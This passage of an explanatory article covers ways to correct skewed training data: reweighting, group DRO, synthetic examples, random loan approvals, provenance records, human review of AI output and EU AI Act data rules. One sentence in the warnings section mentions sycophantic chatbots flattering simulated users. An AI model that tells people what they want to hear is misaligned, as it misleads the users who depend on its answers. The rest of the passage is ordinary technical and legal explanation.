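Reweighting counts some training records more heavily than others so that the sample matches the target population. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. Among people with a positive result, the 360 ill people from A count as 200 and the 20 from B count as 100. The weighted total with a positive result is 500, so the model predicts a 300/500, or 60%, chance of illness. The same calculation gives 20% after a negative result.

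| Group and result | True risk | Original model | Reweighted model | Model that includes the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 80% | 76% | 60% | 80% |
| A, negative | 10% | 12% | 20% | 10% |
| B, positive | 40% | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| B, negative | 30% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Right decisions for A | – | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Right decisions for B | – | 55% | 55% | 65% |

The reweighted predictions are right on average for the hospital but wrong for both groups. After a positive result, the error for B falls from 36 points to 20, while the error for A rises from 4 points to 20. A hospital that treats anyone with a predicted risk above 50% would still treat the same patients, so it would be right about only 55% of group B. The weights can change decisions at other cut-offs. At 70%, the original model would lead the hospital to treat everyone who tested positive, although only 60% of them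 are ill, while the reweighted model would lead it to treat nobody.

Reweighting also increases random error, because the result depends heavily on 100 people. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000²/(900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. The prediction after a positive result would typically differ from the hospital's true average by 3.6 points, compared with 2 points if the clinic had recruited 500 people from each group.

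Including the group in the model removes the bias and raises accuracy for B to 65%, but the hospital then treats nobody in that group. The weights don't change such a model's predictions, because all the records behind each prediction have the same weight. The hospital must also know each new patient's group, and in some fields, such as American lending, the law forbids using characteristics like race or gender.

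### When weights fail

Reweighting needs at least some records from every group. If the clinic had 999 people from A and one from B, that one person would count 500 times and the effective sample size would be about 4. With nobody from B, the clinic would have nothing to reweight and could only assume that a test result means the same thing in both groups, which is false in this example.

Weighting records by group also fails when illness affects who enters the data. If half of the ill people in group B never reached the clinic, the observed risk of illness after a positive result in B would be 25% instead of 40%, and counting each of B's records five times would leave it at 25%.

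### Collecting more records

The clinic could recruit more people from group B. For the model that includes the group, the estimated risk after a positive result in B is based on 50 people and is typically off by 7 percentage points. Reducing that error to 2 points takes 600 people with positive results, or about 1,200 people from B in total, which is 1,100 more than the clinic has. If it kept recruiting as before, it would need 11,000 more patients to reach that total. If it recruited only from group B, it would need just the 1,100, though each might cost more to find.

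The extra records must represent group B. If the clinic collected them from hospital wards, where more people are ill, it would replace a random error with a bias. More records also cannot make the blood test more informative for group B. The clinic would have to measure something else to get that information.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all records, so a small group has little influence on the result. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which calculates the average penalty for each group and minimises the highest one. In practice, the program keeps raising the weight of whichever group is doing worst. The method requires a group label for each training example, but not for the people on whom the model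 is later used.

The researchers tested it on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In the first, a network had to tell waterbirds from land birds, and most pictures of waterbirds had water in the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the second, the network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. In the third, it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction.

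| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | 82.5% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO alone did not improve the hair-colour results and barely improved the sentence results. A large network can learn its training examples so thoroughly that its penalty is close to zero for every group, which leaves no worst-off group to improve. The network still fails on new examples from the rare group, because it has memorised the few it saw. Reweighting has the same weakness, since multiplying a penalty near zero by five still leaves it near zero. Group DRO worked once the researchers prevented perfect memorisation, either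 by stopping training early or, in the two image tasks, by adding a strong penalty on large weights.

Sagawa and colleagues report that their early-stopped models lost 1 to 3 points of average accuracy compared with ordinary models that also stopped early. A developer would more naturally compare them with the best ordinary model, and on the bird data that loss is 4 points. The strong penalty on weights lowered average accuracy less on the same data, giving 96.6% on average and 84.6% for the worst group.

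In the clinic, group DRO would do much more harm. Suppose the model uses only the test result. The lowest average penalty it can reach for group B is 0.642 per person, with predictions of 40% and 30%. Those predictions give group A an average penalty of 0.638, so B still has the higher penalty and training stops there. The model now applies B's risks to everyone. The clinic would treat nobody, and it would be right about 65% of group B but only 55% of group A, down from 85%. This happens because the blood test is less informative in B, so B's penalty stays high whatever the model predicts. Group DRO is suited to cases where a group does badly because the model relies on a misleading clue, but it can do serious damage when the group's cases are harder to predict.

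### What later comparisons found

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of method. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four deliberately skewed datasets. One was for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In its training images, pacemakers usually went with fluid. This link held in 95% of images of one sex and 80% of images of the other, but was absent from the test images. The ordinary models relied on the pacemakers, and their accuracy differed between the sexes on the skewed data. The obvious response would be to balance or reweight the sexes.

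Grouping by sex, or by its counterpart in the other datasets, reduced performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The training images already contained equal numbers of each sex, so reweighting by sex did not weaken the misleading link between pacemakers and the diagnosis. Grouping by the combination of pacemaker and diagnosis worked much better. With those groups, group DRO and balanced sampling on average raised accuracy for the worse-off sex or its counterpart from 70.5% to 77.9%, and halved the gap from 6.4 points to 3.2. Some wrong group labels did little harm, and both methods still outperformed ordinary training when more than 10% were wrong.

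The design imitates a real case. Weng and colleagues had balanced the sexes, but their chest X-ray models still performed differently for men and women. According to Alloula and colleagues, Olesen and colleagues later found that men and women in the images differed in how often they had chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which the model used as clues. When the test images were matched for these devices, the model was equally accurate for both sexes. A developer therefore needs to find out why a model does badly on a group before choosing a remedy. Alloula and colleagues already knew the cause because they had created the skew, and they tested only misleading clues, not groups with too few examples.

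Methods that correct for a skewed sample vary widely in their effect on average accuracy. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports that, on standard datasets, Group DRO lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 92.9% for hair colour but raised it from 85.4% to 88.9% for online comments. In the same comparison, retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data, which takes less computation, lowered it from 88.6% to 78.9% for chest X-rays. In a text-labelling task, *STaR-DRO* (2026) found that standard DRO reduced the average penalty across groups but scored 1.4 to 2.1 points lower than ordinary training at assigning the labels. A modified version scored 1.1 points higher than ordinary training.

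Group DRO also relies on each group's training examples representing that group, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out. If the clinic's patients from group B were unusually ill, the method would concentrate on unrepresentative patients.

Many developers lack group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports better accuracy for the worst-off group than group DRO while using fewer labels. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training itself. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the method trains an ordinary model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong, using them as stand-ins for the minority. In the clinic, the original model misclassified 180 people in its training data, of whom only 45 were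 from group B. The other 135 were from group A and had misleading test results. Giving all 180 extra weight would raise B's influence but would also teach the model a lot of noise.

### Synthetic examples

When real examples are scarce, developers can copy or generate them. Including each of group B's records nine times has the same effect as giving it a weight of nine, and adds no information. Generating new patients with a model fitted to group B has a similar limit. If 24 of the 50 people who tested positive happened to be ill instead of the expected 20, the model would estimate their risk at 48% instead of 40%. Five thousand generated patients would reproduce this error with a conventional margin of only about 1.4 points, so the estimate would look much more precise than it is.

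Generated examples can help if they add knowledge that the original records lack. Someone who knows that the background does not determine a bird's species can generate images of waterbirds on land to teach the network to ignore the water. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested an automated version against group DRO and other methods, with little training data and very few examples of the minority groups. The automated method changes an image just enough to reverse the model's decision, which reveals what the model relies on. It then adds such images to the training data. It was the most consistently effective method they tested, though Bender had helped invent it.

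Most of the methods needed group labels, and an automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly when the minority was very small. The methods were also hard to tune, because the data set aside for choosing a model's settings contained too few minority examples to show which settings worked. Generated examples can introduce a new skew. For example, an image generator may draw young women whenever a description does not specify a person's age or sex.

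### Approving some rejected applicants at random

A lender can't learn from any of these methods whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can find out about such applicants by approving a few of them at random, which researchers call exploration. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans. The lender would normally approve 6,000, of whom 10% would default, and refuse the other 4,000, of whom 30% would default if approved. If it approves a random 2% of those 4,000, it makes 80 extra loans, and about 24 of those borrowers default.

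Each of the 80 had a 2% chance of approval, so each stands for 50 refused applicants. Counting them 50 times gives 1,200 defaults among 4,000 people. Adding the 600 defaults among approved applicants gives 1,800 in 10,000, or 18%, the correct rate for all applicants. The lender's ordinary records would have shown 10%. This works even if defaulters and repayers among the refused look identical on paper, because chance alone determined who among them got a loan. Discarding some records of crimes found on patrol, in proportion to patrols, serves the same purpose.

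The estimate is correct on average but imprecise. If 30 of the 80 borrowers defaulted instead of 24, the estimated default rate among the refused would rise from 30% to 37.5%. For estimating the overall default rate, the 6,080 loans have an effective sample size of only about 485. Approving 10% of the refused and counting each 10 times would raise the effective sample size to about 2,200.

Small groups take especially long to assess. Suppose that, in every 10,000 applications, 400 of the refused applicants have an occupation with a true default rate of 15%, which the lender would accept if it knew. If each has a 2% chance of approval, the lender makes eight loans to this group per 10,000 applications. It needs about 200 loans to estimate the group's default rate with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, so it would have to process 250,000 applications. It could speed this up by approving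 more people whose predicted risk is uncertain or close to the cut-off, and fewer whose risk is clearly high. The calculation still works if the lender records each person's chance of approval and nobody's chance is zero.

The cost of the random loans depends on how much the lender loses on a default. If it earns $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, its 6,000 ordinary loans earn $3 million. The 80 random loans lose $40,000, or 1.3% of that profit. If the lender discovers a group it has been wrongly refusing, it can earn the money back by lending to that group.

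Exploration can also harm borrowers, since about 24 of the 80 will default and may end up with debts and a worse credit record. The lender could keep these loans small, but then it would learn less about how people repay large ones. It doesn't need to refuse good applicants at random, because its records already show how they repay. Without exploration, the lender would refuse everyone like these borrowers, and none of them could show that its estimate was wrong. Some people may still object to letting chance decide between two applicants with identical files.

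The case for exploration is weaker where a mistake harms other people. A court that released 2% of the defendants it considered dangerous would learn how accurate its predictions were, but those defendants might harm someone. Sending an occasional police patrol to a random area carries much less risk. Exploration also does not stop a prediction from changing the outcome. If high interest rates cause defaults, borrowers approved at random and charged those rates will default more often too.

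### Keeping track of generated data

In loops where models learn from other models' output, developers need to know which data people produced. They cannot reliably tell afterwards, so they should ideally record it when the data is created or collected. A useful provenance record would give each example's source and date, the model that generated it, if any, and whether any person who labelled it had seen a model's suggestion.

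Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives a rough estimate of how much such records could help. In the earlier example, where models supplied 80% of the new data, the excess skew could reach 10 points. If developers could identify and remove half of the generated examples, that limit would fall to 6 points, and removing nine-tenths would lower it to 2.8.

The EU's AI Act now requires some of this information. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial, and those whose systems were already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Developers could use the marks to filter training data, but text that people copied from a chatbot before the rule took effect has no mark, and editing can remove a mark.

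Keeping the original data slows deterioration, but developers also need new human data, because language and the world change. The new data corrects a feedback loop only if people produce it independently of the model. A developer could therefore have a random tenth of new items labelled without suggestions and compare the results with the rest. With 10,000 items, a difference of more than about 3 percentage points in how often people choose a label would be unlikely to arise by chance. Annotators in the vaccination study chose a model's proposed labels about twice as often when they could see them, so this check would easily have detected the influence. The developer would lose the time that suggestions were meant to save on those items.

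### Independent judgement and warnings

People are often advised to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. This prevents them from copying its answer to the case in front of them, and it leaves a record of what they thought. But they can still learn the AI's bias over many cases, as people did in the faces experiment even though they always answered first. A hospital that relies on its radiologists' first opinions would therefore also need some radiologists who rarely use the model, or regular periods when they all work without it.

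Warnings are cheap but unreliable. Their benefit varied between the tissue experiments, and they only partly protected the simulated users of sycophantic chatbots.

### Human review

Companies often have people check an AI's output before they use it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how the design of the review affects the result in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. Half could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to type the right one. Everyone checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, in which four of the AI's figures were wrong.

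Having to type a correction made people more likely to accept the AI's figures, whether the figures were right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type one, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Equally accurate labels are not enough to interrupt a feedback loop, because the pattern of errors also matters. Earlier research that Beck and colleagues cite found that the errors people leave in a machine's labels are more systematic than the errors they make when labelling alone. If a reviewer accepts an AI's mistake, the next model can learn it, whereas needless corrections may partly cancel out. A company that wants independent labels could remove the incentive to agree by making it take the same effort to accept a label as to correct it, for example by having reviewers type the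 figure every time.

Reviewers did worst when checking a figure required understanding the reporting rules. They caught 82% of the figures with a misspelt number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules to spot. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the rules, and only 21% of reviewers accepted it.

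A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did starting with three wrong figures instead of three correct ones. People's attitudes predicted their performance better than their age or sex did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI a week or more earlier, the sceptical ones were more accurate. They missed fewer of the AI's errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. This correlation does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

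### What European law requires

The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. *Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires their training and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the people and place where the system will be used. Developers must document where the data came from, identify gaps, and look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

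The Act therefore defines representativeness by purpose, so a developer could not justify selling the clinic's model to the hospital because its data matched the clinic's patients. But data with equal numbers from both groups could count as "sufficiently representative" and still produce a model that is wrong for both. The duty to look for harmful biases would have to cover that case.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A lender's model that stays fixed for a year until a new version replaces it may not "continue to learn" in this sense, but Article 10 would still apply to the data used to train the new version.

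The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 15(4) unchanged but postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of these products, the European Commission may limit the requirements where other laws provide equivalent protection.

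Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments do not specify whether refitting a model on new data counts as a significant change. If it does not, a private lender could keep refitting an older model on its own decisions without having to comply.

The amendments also address missing group labels. A new Article 4a, which replaces part of Article 10, allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected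 the bias, which could make it hard to check later whether a feedback loop has brought the bias back.

Technical standards will determine much of what these rules mean in practice. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that prEN 18283, a draft standard on testing for bias under Article 10, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies considerable power to decide what counts as fair. Regulators can already act under equality law. In 2025 the Dutch human rights institute and France's equality regulator each found discrimination in how Facebook's algorithm chose who saw job advertisements.
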